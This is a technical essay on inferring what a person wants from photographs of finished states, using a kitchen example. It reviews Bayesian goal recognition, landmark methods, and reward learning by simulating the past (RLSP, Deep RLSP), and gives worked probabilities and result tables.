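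Suppose before each photograph the cup, plate and fork were in the cupboard, and the vase, window and lamp were already as they appear in it. Every ordinary action has a cost of 1, and β = 1. The eight candidate goals, one for each subset of the three moved items, have equal priors. Laying the full table takes three actions whatever the goal was, so cost(G with O) is always 3.

An agent that wanted only the cup and plate could have stopped after two actions, so Δ is 3 − 2 = 1. An agent that wanted all three items could only have ended in a different state by also doing something pointless, such as flipping the lamp switch. That would have taken four actions, so Δ is 3 − 4 = −1.

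| Items the goal requires | Number of goals | Δ | Likelihood of one photograph | Probability of each goal after one | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Two | 3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| One | 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The last column multiplies the likelihoods, which assumes someone laid the table on three separate occasions. If the first and third photographs came from the same evening, there are only two occasions, and the full goal gets 0.67 instead of 0.86.

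Adding "window closed" to any of the eight goals doesn't change Δ. The window was closed from the start, so the agent needs no extra actions to satisfy the requirement. The agent could also still have ended in a different state at the same cost as before, by flipping the lamp switch or by leaving an item out if the goal allowed it. Since both costs stay the same, the photographs don't change the probability that the principal wants the window closed, and a hundred more like them wouldn't either. The same is true of the vase. Both are untouched facts, meaning they have the same value at the start and in the example.

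The size principle gave the cup and the window the same 8/9 probability of being in the goal, but after three photographs the planner gives the cup 0.95 and leaves the window at 1/2, if that was the prior. The planner's result seems closer to what the photographs justify, although it doesn't help an agent decide whether to leave the window open.

The window would matter if it had been open before one of the photographs. Closing it would then have been a fourth action, which a goal listing only the three items would not require. Δ would be 4 − 3 = 1 for that goal and 4 − 5 = −1 for the goal with "window closed" added, so that photograph would make the longer goal *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the shorter one.

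The rule about untouched facts has an exception when a goal lists all six facts. The only acceptable end state is then the photographed one, so Δ is −∞ and the likelihood rises from 0.73 to 1. The second photograph rules out these goals because it shows the lamp off. If all three photographs had shown the lamp on, the six-fact goal would be about 2.6 times as likely as the goal of laying the table, only because it allows no other end state.

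The figures also depend on β, which can't be determined from the photographs. At β = 3, a single photograph gives the full goal a probability of 0.86, the same as three photographs do at β = 1. Meneguzzi and Pereira mention work by Masters and Sardina that estimates how rational the agent is and adjusts the formula accordingly, but the estimate would have to come from the agent's behaviour.

A low β also makes it less safe to assume that the lowest-cost plan dominates. There are six ways to lay the table in three actions, but 24 ways to lay it and flip the lamp switch once. With each plan weighted by exp(−cost), the six short plans have a total weight of 0.30 and the 24 longer ones 0.44. An agent with the full goal would then be more likely to end with the lamp flipped, but the formula makes that outcome less likely. At β = 3 the short plans outweigh the longer ones by five to one, so the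 approximation at least ranks the two outcomes correctly. The calculation above is best read as a ranking of the goals, since its probabilities could easily be off.

### Landmarks: recognition without repeated planning

Running a planner twice for every goal takes a lot of computation. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) avoids this by using landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. For instance, to stack block R on block E, an agent must at some point be holding R while nothing is on top of E. Finding all the landmarks is as hard as planning, but a fast algorithm finds many of them and only has to run once per problem.

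The recogniser then checks which landmarks the agent has achieved. For each fact in a goal, it calculates the share of that fact's landmarks achieved so far, and the goal's score is the average of these shares. In an example with the candidates "red", "bed" and "sad", the observer sees the agent lift E off A and put it on D. "Red" consists of four facts, with shares of 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3, so its score is about 0.67. "Bed" scores 0.54 and "sad" 0.58. A second version, which gives less weight to landmarks that several candidates share, also ranks "red" first, with 0.58 against 0.42 and 0.44.

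Unlike most recognisers, this one takes states as easily as actions. Pereira and colleagues say that states make the job much easier, because the program can compare them directly with the landmarks. A photograph can therefore serve as input, but the scores don't distinguish between the goals that fit it. The photographed room meets all the requirements of both "cup on the table" and "cup, plate and fork on the table", so both goals score 1, as does every other non-empty goal that fits. Weighting the landmarks doesn't help, because a goal whose landmarks have all been achieved scores 1 whatever their weights.

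Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always ranks first, possibly tied with others, when the observer sees every action without error. The theorem excludes lists in which one candidate is part of another, as in the kitchen. They explain that any measure of distance to the goal will then favour the smaller candidate until the agent has gone past it. When only the cup is out, and each item's landmarks are "in the cupboard" and "on the table", "cup on the table" scores 1 and the full goal scores 2/3. Once the table is laid they tie, since landmarks only measure whether the agent has done what a goal requires. The cost comparison separates them because it also counts actions the goal didn't require.

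### Agents who plan badly or have habits

Ramírez and Geffner's method allows for an agent that takes an inefficient route, but it assumes that the agent can still reach its goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that make irreversible mistakes. In one of its mazes, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door without noticing that it needed to collect more keys. The agent can no longer reach the gem, so a method that scores each goal by the plans that reach it would rule out the true goal.

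The model agent looks ahead only as far as a randomly drawn search budget allows, carries out the resulting partial plan, and plans again when it runs out of steps or something unexpected happens. The recogniser, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When it observes a new state, it extends the plans that are too short and gives more weight to guesses that match what happened.

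Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a baseline, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent knows the best course of action but makes random errors in following it. For each domain, they also built a version of the baseline that was given the test runs in advance. With a quarter of each run observed, SIPS ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of the maze problems, against 44 per cent for the baseline with advance access. With three quarters observed, that baseline did better, at 80 per cent against 74 for SIPS. Across ten runs that eight people also judged, SIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the human averages, compared with 0.51 for the baseline. One reason is that the baseline treats turning back as a fairly normal random error, so it continued to favour the wrong gem after the agent had visibly changed direction.

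SIPS takes states as observations, so in principle its only observation could be a photograph of the final state. It would then have to simulate complete runs for every goal and keep those that ended in the right state, which would waste most of the simulations. Its ability to recognise failed attempts would not help either, because the principal has already said that the result is acceptable. And laying a table takes so little planning that a short-sighted agent would probably do it much as an optimal one would.

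People also have habits that planning errors don't explain. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who always walks to the grocery via a park to the north, although another route is just as short. If this person sets off to the east, they are probably going to work, but a recogniser that only compares distances can't infer this. GRAIL learns such habits by training one policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) per candidate goal to imitate demonstrations. It then picks the goal whose policy predicts the observed actions with the smallest average error.

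In a small grid world with two goals and a demonstrator with fixed habits, GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from 20 to 40 per cent of the path. A recogniser that had learned optimal behaviour by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When there were six goals, the demonstrator made needless turns and 30 per cent of the path was visible, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and the other recogniser scored 0.57. But the other recogniser did slightly better when the demonstrator took optimal paths to one of two goals and only 10 per cent of the path was visible, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for the three versions of GRAIL.

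GRAIL cannot score candidate goals from a photograph, because its score is an average over observed actions and a photograph contains none. It also needs demonstrations labelled with each candidate goal, and a principal who could supply those would have little need for photographs.

### How far to trust the test results

Most published accuracy figures come from a few collections of test problems, in which a few heuristic planners generated the hidden plans. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, asked whether a recogniser that succeeds on one plan for a goal also succeeds on others. They generated five plans for each goal and tested the landmark method on each. In their opening example, with half the actions hidden, the method recognised the right tower of blocks from only one of the five plans.

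One of the measures they report is precision, the share of the selected goals that are correct. It depends on how many of the five versions the recogniser must solve before a goal counts as recognised:

| Actions observed | No requirement | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81 | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 50% | 91 | 90 | 80 | 54 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

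The first column is only an upper bound, because every goal passes when there is no requirement. The drop from 57 to 13 is more informative. Success depends heavily on which plan the agent happened to choose and which of its actions the observer saw when there are few observations, but hardly at all when the whole plan is visible.

Using only final states partly avoids the problem. All six optimal ways of laying the table produce the same final photograph, so the order of the steps can't affect a recogniser that uses only the result. It can still make errors when equally good plans for a goal leave other things in the room in different states. Meneguzzi and Pereira report a related finding in route planning, where Masters and Sardina got similar results in less than half the time by using a single observation instead of the whole sequence.

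Language models add general knowledge about what people tend to want. In tests by Gusmão and colleagues, GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, was correct 47 per cent of the time when shown a tenth of the actions and 79 per cent when shown all of them. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B reached 97 per cent with all the actions. In a domain with long plans for dock-worker robots, GPT-5.4 reached only 54 per cent with the complete plan. Some of its errors came from working out the consequences of actions. In one problem, it was given every action and still described the wrong final stack of ten blocks.

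A photograph would remove that source of error by showing the final state directly. It should particularly suit GPT-OSS, which often compared the resulting facts with each candidate goal. But simply counting matching facts has the same weakness as landmarks, because all the goals that fit the photograph match completely. A language model would have to break the tie with general knowledge, for instance that people set out plates to eat from them and don't want their vases broken.

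Such knowledge belongs in the prior, but Meneguzzi and Pereira found that virtually all goal recognition methods use equal priors. For the window and the vase, the planner's likelihoods are the same either way, so only the prior can decide between the goals. Gusmão and colleagues give some reason for caution about using language models here, because they found that GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores and that it tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list.

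### When the true goal is not on the list

All these methods choose from a given list of candidate goals. Pereira and colleagues define the task so that the list always includes the true goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the finite list a limitation of their work, since people can have infinitely many goals, and Elhadad and colleagues leave recognition with an open list to future research.

Suppose the kitchen list has every subset of the three items except the full set. After three photographs, each of the three two-item goals has a probability of 0.31, for a total of 0.92. The agent would be quite sure that the principal wanted exactly two items, and unsure only about which one to leave in the cupboard. A warning sign is visible in the likelihoods before Bayes' rule rescales them to add up to 1. The average likelihood of the three photographs is 0.009 without the full goal on the list,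 compared with 0.057 with it. But a wrong value of β can also lower the average, so the agent would need some idea of what average is normal.

End-state examples allow one reliable check on the list of candidates. The true goal must hold in every photograph, so if no candidate does, the list doesn't include the true goal. With the landmark method, no candidate would then score 1. The check misses the error in the kitchen example because "cup and plate on the table" holds in all three photographs even though it isn't the whole goal.

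GRAIL has no such check and selects the policy with the smallest error, however large that error is. The language models could not reject the list either, because the prompt required the candidates' scores to add up to 1.

One remedy is to generate the list from the photographs by taking every conjunction that fits them. That gives 32 goals in the kitchen, and because the untouched facts don't affect Δ, the planner only has to compare the eight subsets of moved items. The number of subsets still doubles with each additional moved item. Even a complete list of conjunctions leaves out the goal of a principal who would accept either a fork or a spoon. If one photograph showed a fork and the next a spoon, no conjunction that mentioned either would fit both photographs. The best remaining candidate would be "cup and plate on the table", so the agent would lay a table with no cutlery.

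## Reconstructing the unseen past from the final state

The planner comparison left the vase and the window at their prior probabilities because, in that model of the kitchen, laying the table never disturbs either of them. In a real kitchen, someone carrying plates could easily knock over a vase. An agent can allow for this by considering every history that could have ended in the photographed state, and adding up the probabilities of those histories under each candidate goal:

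P(s | G) = Σ P(h | G), summed over all histories h that end in s

Here *s* is the photographed state, and a history is a start state followed by a sequence of actions. An untouched fact is evidence that the principal cares about it to the extent that an indifferent person would have been likely to change it.

### An intact vase as evidence

Suppose the vase stands on the floor between the cupboard and the table. The short route knocks it over, and a detour around it costs 2 more. If people choose a route with a probability proportional to exp(−β · cost), then at β = 1 someone who doesn't care about the vase takes the detour with probability

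e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.12

Someone who would never break the vase always takes the detour, so an intact vase is 1/0.12, or about 8.4, times as likely if the person cares as if they don't. With equal priors, the probability that they care rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If the person merely dislikes breaking vases, and assigns a penalty of 5 to a broken one, they take the detour 95 per cent of the time and the ratio is still 8.0.

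The ratio depends much more on the layout of the room and on β:

| Situation | Chance that an indifferent person leaves the vase intact | Ratio in favour of "cares" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detour, β = 1 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| Four equally long detours, β = 1 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| One detour, β = 0.5 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| One detour, β = 3 | 0.002 | 404 |
| Vase in a far corner, 4 extra to go and break it, β = 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

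With four detours, an indifferent person has more ways to miss the vase by chance. A method that considers only the most efficient plan would not account for this. In the last row, no sensible route passes the vase, so it would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it.

The ratio is about 590 if the vase survived three separate evenings, or about 70 if the first and third photographs come from the same evening. Both figures assume that the person laying the table shares the principal's preferences and that nobody has replaced a broken vase.

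The same reasoning applies to the window. If an indifferent person would leave it open on half of all evenings, finding it closed on all three evenings favours "cares" by 8 to 1, the same factor that the size principle gave for every shared fact.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In the paper's example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she avoided it on purpose.

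RLSP describes what Alice wants with a reward, a number for each state, instead of a goal that a state either satisfies or doesn't. The reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

The list f(s) contains measurements such as the number of broken vases, and θ contains a weight for each. A negative weight on broken vases means that Alice wants to avoid them. The model assumes that Alice, like the person in the vase calculation, usually but not always takes the better option. The likelihood of the observed state s₀ is then

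p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum covers every trajectory τ of a given length that ends in s₀.

The algorithm looks for the weights that make this likelihood as large as possible, allowing for a prior that favours small weights. It starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly:

1. For each past that could have led to s₀, work out which change in the weights would make that past more likely.
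2. Average these changes, giving more influence to pasts that are more probable under the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights in the direction of the average.

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) starts from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a demonstration. RLSP has no demonstration, so it sums over all the possible ones. It computes these sums one time step at a time with dynamic programming, which avoids listing every past separately.

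Shah and colleagues make two assumptions that they call unrealistic, that the robot knows exactly how actions change the world and that a programmer has chosen the features by hand. They consider both necessary when the only evidence is a single state. Without knowing how the world works, the robot could hardly tell whether Alice caused something or it would have happened anyway.

### Results in the test environments

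A robot that starts in s₀ and follows only the inferred reward will probably do nothing, because that reward usually ranks s₀ highest. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a specified reward that left out something Alice wanted, and added the inferred reward to it. They compared RLSP with three baselines. The first follows the specified reward alone, the second also penalises any deviation from the features of s₀, and the third, relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

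| Environment | Specified reward | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
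| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with a vase, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the agent walked around the vase. RLSP also gave carpets a small positive weight, only because most paths to Alice's door cross a carpet.

The second environment adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty made the robot break the train immediately, since that kept the train where it was. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because no preference about where the train was would help explain s₀.

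In the apple collection environment, the specified reward is zero everywhere, and the only clue to what Alice wants is that a basket that used to be empty now holds two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket and continued picking them. The baselines' objectives did not reward picking apples.

The batteries environment has a train that stops after ten time steps without a new battery. The room started with two batteries and has one left. In the hard version, the specified reward covers only the purple door. The two penalties counted use of the last battery as harmful, while RLSP delivered it to the train. The final state was consistent with Alice wanting the train to run or just wanting fewer batteries lying around, so RLSP put some weight on each. Either preference leads to the right action here, but might not in another room.

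RLSP broke the far-away vase. Alice's shortest path didn't go near the vase, but the robot's did. This is the case in the last row of the earlier vase table, where an intact vase is almost no evidence of what Alice wants. The two penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

### When the start or the time is unknown

In these tests the robot knew Alice's starting state. Shah and colleagues also ran RLSP treating every start state as equally likely. In both the room with a vase and the toy train environment, the penalty on broken vases shrank because many of the newly possible pasts never took Alice near a vase. The weight on apples in the basket also fell, because one or two might have been there already. The robot still behaved correctly in both versions of the batteries environment and harvested apples well.

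The far-away vase survived this time. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest path would have gone through the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she cared about it. Shah and colleagues explain that considering more pasts keeps RLSP from overfitting to the few that fit a known start. Here, the robot reached the right answer by considering a journey Alice never made.

RLSP must also assume how long Alice has been active. If the assumed time is too short, she could have had many different goals, and the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she cares about her tasks. For example, if she collected two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 time steps, it infers that she didn't want apples very much. According to Shah and colleagues, as the assumption becomes less accurate, performance gradually falls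 to the level the robot would reach using only the specified reward.

### What carries over to chosen photographs

Shah and colleagues distinguish their problem from one in which a designer picks a goal state. The state of the room resulted from Alice living in it, whereas the principal in the kitchen chose the photographs as examples.

The argument about accidents also applies to photographs. An intact vase in a photograph is informative only if the work done before it was taken put the vase at risk. A robot that learns from the photographs might therefore break a vase, as in the far-away vase example, when it takes a route nobody used before, such as one to a different cupboard to fetch the plates.

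The assumption that a state reflects someone's preferences is safer for these three photographs than for a room someone lives in. The room may be messy because its occupant is busy, whereas the principal has looked at the three results and accepted them. But the history behind a photograph may be very short. If the principal laid the table three times in ten minutes to take the pictures, the vase was unlikely to get broken in that time. RLSP should then assume a past of ten minutes, even if the vase has stood there for years.

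In both cases, RLSP finds only preferences that people's actions helped to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there.

### The state as an implicit choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a more direct way to interpret a state. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as approximately rational choices from a set of options, including options that nobody listed. A pristine carpet beside a paved path suggests that people chose a world with a clean carpet over one with a dirty carpet. The probability of the observed state is then

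P(s | r) = exp(β · R(s)) / Σ exp(β · R(s′))

where R(s) is the average reward of all the histories that end in *s*, and the sum covers every state *s′* that could have resulted instead.

This formula resembles RLSP's likelihood, but RLSP adds up the probabilities of histories, while this formula averages their rewards before computing a probability. With one short route and one detour, both methods give an indifferent person a 0.12 chance of leaving the vase intact. With four equally long detours, RLSP's probability rises to 0.35, but the implicit-choice probability stays at 0.12 because the average reward is the same for four detours as for one.

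Suppose there are two detours, one with an extra cost of 2 and the other with an extra cost of 10. Hardly anyone would take the longer one, so the sum stays at 0.12. But the average extra cost rises to 6, and the implicit-choice probability falls to about 0.002. Adding a route that people would almost never use therefore makes the intact vase almost fifty times stronger as evidence under the implicit-choice model. The sum over histories seems the better model for an accidental result like this.

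The idea of a choice fits the photographs better than it fits Alice's room, because the principal chose the photographs. The options are the pictures the principal could have supplied, which an agent would have to guess. If every available picture showed a closed window, the agent could not infer from the three chosen ones that the principal wants the window closed. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

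### Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP works only where a computer can go through every state, which limits it to small grids. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to simulated robots with continuous movements. This version, Deep RLSP, samples possible pasts by working backwards from the final state. One neural network predicts the last action from the state it led to, and another predicts the state before that action. Deep RLSP repeats these two predictions to build up a past.

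The algorithm then simulates forwards from the beginning of each past, using the behaviour that its current guess about the reward would produce. It raises the weight of features that are more common in the backward runs and lowers the weight of those more common in the forward runs. Suppose the current guess is that the user wants the vase broken. The simulated user then breaks it in the forward runs, but the backward runs contain an intact vase because they all start from a state that has one. The algorithm therefore gives more weight to an intact vase in its next guess.

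Deep RLSP also learns its features from a record of how the environment behaves, so nobody has to write them by hand. Lindner and colleagues still kept the reward a weighted sum of features. They explain that a network free to learn any reward from one state might reward only that exact state. Such a reward corresponds to the most specific goal in the concept learning problem.

They first checked Deep RLSP with hand-written features in the 2019 grids. It recovered the desired behaviour from a single state wherever the exact algorithm did. They then tested it on simulated bodies that had to balance, run or hop, giving it states sampled from a trained expert. The table shows the average reward after one such state. AverageFeatures is a simple alternative that rewards states for resembling the observed one and ignores how that state came about. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received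 the expert's action and the next state.

| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, falling ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, falling costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

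Each learned result averages only three runs, and some vary a lot. Even so, AverageFeatures, which ignores the past, did much better than Deep RLSP at running backwards. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a single state specifies running very well. They gave the methods each body's position and also its joint velocities, which an ordinary photograph would not show.

Reconstructing the past helped with less obvious skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. Nothing that AverageFeatures learned looked like the original skill. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match it closely. AverageFeatures also failed in several of the grids, where the task was to infer which features of the room someone had deliberately preserved. In the kitchen, it would assign the closed window as much value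 as the cup, as the size principle did.

Lindner and colleagues found it hard to train good enough backward models. They simulated at most ten steps into the past for the balancing skill, because errors accumulate. Their model also assumes that a single person shaped the environment. This assumption can fail in a shared kitchen, where one person may have closed the window against another's wishes.

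### Reading arrangements without simulating a past

In recent work, household robots mostly learn preferences directly from where people put things. *ConSOR* (2023) infers how someone wants a set of objects organised from those already in place, for example in a half-filled pantry sorted by meal. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) also use earlier arrangements by the same person. They asked 72 people to each arrange six sets of household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges and other storage, and generated 110,000 test problems from the results.

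Models that used both the current scene and earlier arrangements did better than those that used only one. The study's new model, based on a large language model, records everywhere a person has put each kind of object. If someone stores peanut butter on two different shelves, the model treats both as acceptable. It reproduced people's arrangements more accurately than the other models, and 108 online raters placed it among the top two in all three types of environment.

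*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) tries to explain such arrangements with spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense reasons. Its planner can then weight them differently, for instance to favour convenience over appearance.

These methods learn from many real arrangements without a model of how each one came about, but they don't make the distinction RLSP was designed to make between intended and incidental features of the final state. A jar may be on the top shelf because its owner wants it there or because the other shelves were full that day, and the final arrangement looks the same either way. Reconstructing past actions from ordinary images might help to distinguish these cases. *Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning* (2022) tests vision models on inferring from a single image which actions a person has already carried out, and in what order.

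### Inferring a goal from one snapshot

People can infer past events from very little evidence. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews experiments in which even young children looked at a dresser with some drawers open and inferred whether someone had been searching or playing. People also consider what could have happened without anyone's help. They usually attribute an orderly arrangement to a person, but this tendency can disappear or even reverse if gravity could have produced the same order. A robot needs similar knowledge to separate Alice's effects from those of a toy train.

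Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, compared people's inferences with a model. They drew rooms on a 7 × 7 grid, with up to three doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped. The model calculates

P(s | d, g) = Σ P(s | t) · P(t | d, g)

where *s* is the scene, *d* the door, *g* the goal and *t* a path. Efficient paths are more probable. The person may drop the crumbs at any point on the path with equal probability, so P(s | t) is one divided by the path's length, or zero if the path misses the crumbs.

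Lopez-Brau and colleagues estimated the sum by rejection sampling: they simulated paths and discarded those that missed the crumbs. They drew 1,000 combinations of door and goal and simulated 1,000 paths for each, which gave over 300,000 paths per goal. Most of these paths are discarded because a random path rarely passes through one particular square.

Three experiments were run with 40 participants each. In the first, participants judged which door and goal a person had used in each of 23 rooms. Their average judgements correlated at 0.94 with the model's probabilities, compared with 0.49 for a statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal.

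In the second experiment, people drew the path they thought the person had taken. On average, the model gave these paths a probability about 17,000 times higher than a baseline that wandered at random without turning straight back. This is a weak test, because almost any model of someone walking efficiently towards a goal would beat that baseline. The doors and goals in the drawings are more convincing evidence, because they correlated at 0.89 with the judgements from the first experiment.

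In the third experiment, participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been there. The model's correlation with their judgments fell to 0.76, compared with 0.19 for surface features. Participants differed most from the model when one answer was only somewhat more likely than the other.

### Tracing paths backwards

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, made this kind of inference much cheaper. Their observer sees the agent itself at one moment and has to work out where it is going. Their algorithm borrows from computer graphics, where programs often trace light backwards from the camera because most light from a lamp never reaches it. For each candidate goal, the algorithm takes a sample as follows:

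1. Start from the observed state and simulate the agent forwards until it reaches the goal.
2. Return to the observed state and choose a plausible previous state, then one before that, and so on. Favour states from which an agent with this goal would probably have made the observed move.
3. After each step, stop with a fixed probability, and adjust the sample's weight so that stopping doesn't bias the result.
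4. Multiply by the prior probability of the start state and divide by the length of the whole path, since the snapshot could have come from any moment along it.

Every sampled path passes through the observed state, so none is wasted. Chandra and colleagues report that 10 samples per goal give results comparable to the earlier 300,000. They measured error as the total variation distance from a reference answer. This distance is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

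| Task | Rejection sampling, 10 samples | Backward tracing, 10 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, two possible doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Grid, start anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Locked doors, agent holds no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Word blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

These errors are measured against backward tracing with 1,000 samples. When measured against 10,000 rejection samples instead, the two errors in the locked-door task were 0.672 and 0.410, so the advantage is smaller but still clear. Ten samples seem to be plenty for the simple grid, but the average error of 0.358 for the blocks could be improved.

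Chandra and colleagues also compared the model with people in three studies, each with 200 participants. In the first, people saw an agent on a grid and judged which of three gems it wanted. In the second, locked doors blocked the gems, so an agent standing next to a green key might want the blue gem behind a green door. In the third, a fire alarm had interrupted someone who was spelling a word with blocks, and people judged which blocks the person had touched. The model's answers correlated strongly with people's in all three. The locked-door study left out some positions that an agent would have no reason to visit, because repeated questions about them confused participants, so it doesn't show how well the model matches people when behaviour looks strange.

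Unlike RLSP, the algorithm doesn't need to know how long the agent has been active. Chandra and colleagues describe RLSP as highly sensitive to that duration, a harsher judgement than Shah and colleagues' own. RLSP also assumes that the observation comes at the end of the agent's activity, whereas a snapshot usually shows the agent partway through a task.

An agent that mistook an end-state example for an ordinary snapshot would keep goals that it should rule out. The second kitchen photograph shows a laid table with the lamp off. If it was taken partway through the work, the person might still have been about to switch the lamp on. Suppose the person takes only necessary actions, in random order, and the camera is equally likely to catch any state from start to finish. The photograph then has a probability of 1/4 if the goal is a laid table and 1/20 if the goal also requires the lamp on.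 With equal priors, the second goal still has a probability of 1/6. The correct probability is zero, because the principal marked the state as acceptable with the lamp off.

To work with such a photograph, backward tracing needs to drop the forward half of each path, because the work is already finished. It also needs to replace the division by path length with the probability that an agent with this goal would stop in this state. Chandra and colleagues define each goal as a single state, but eight states satisfy "cup, plate and fork on the table", so the simulated agent would also need a rule for choosing among them.

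## What observing the behaviour would add

Simulating the past is a substitute for watching it. If the principal had supplied three videos instead of three photographs, the agent could see what people changed along the way. Suppose one video shows someone opening the window to air the kitchen and shutting it again before they finish. The photograph would show only a closed window, but the video shows that the person shut it when leaving it open would have saved an action. At β = 1, someone who doesn't care about the window would shut it with probability e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.27. If someone who wants it closed always shuts it, they are about 3.7 times as likely to shut it as someone who is indifferent, so the video is evidence for that preference.

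Watching also helps with the opposite problem, where something changed but nobody wanted the change for its own sake.

### By-products in the final state

A by-product is a fact that became true only because it helped the person reach some other fact, or because they couldn't avoid it. Suppose the kitchen window starts open and swings inwards over the table, so nobody can put the plate down until it is shut. In the earlier calculation, closing the window was an extra action, so it counted as evidence that the principal wanted it closed. Now every plan for laying the table includes closing the window. Whether the goal is only a laid table or also a closed window, it takes 4 actions to reach in the photographed state and 5 in any other. Δ is therefore −1 for both goals, and the photograph is not evidence for one over the other.

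The agent gets this right only if its model includes the obstruction. Models made up of facts and actions often leave obstructions out, because whether one object is in another's way depends on their exact positions and on the route someone takes.

### The cracker box

*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built for this problem. In its main example, a person moves a cracker box into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage, or may have moved it only because it was blocking the bowl. The final state and the list of actions are the same in both cases. The planning model doesn't distinguish them either, since its only stated precondition for moving the bowl is that the person is holding it.

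The system works out the goal from a video in four steps:

1. Track the position of every object, and cut the video into segments in which the person moves one object.
2. For each segment, record which fact became true, such as "cracker box in storage", and check whether the move also cleared a path for something that moved later.
3. If it did both, calculate how well each explanation accounts for the movement, and keep the better one.
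4. Remove facts that were only preconditions for a later part of the goal. If the person heats the food and then puts the bowl back on the table, "bowl on the stove" drops out.

The third step uses this formula:

P(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C(ξ) − C\*(q → g)) / exp(−C\*(s → g))

ξ is the observed path of the box from its start *s* to its end *q*, and C(ξ) is the cost of that path. The condition *g* is either "in storage" or "out of the way". C\*(s → g) is the lowest cost of reaching *g* from *s*, and C\*(q → g) is the lowest cost of reaching it from *q*, which is zero if *g* already holds there. A condition scores well as an explanation if the person used little more effort than the shortest way of achieving it would have taken. To count as out of the way, the box must lie outside the area that the bowl later passed through.

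Suppose the box had to move 20 centimetres to clear the bowl's path and 60 to reach the storage area, and the person moved it 65. At one unit of effort per 10 centimetres, the person wasted 0.5 units if they were storing the box and 4.5 if they were clearing the path. With equal priors, storing is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as clearing the path. If the storage area had been 20 centimetres away and clearing the path had taken 30, the same 65-centimetre move would make clearing the path more likely by a factor of *e*.

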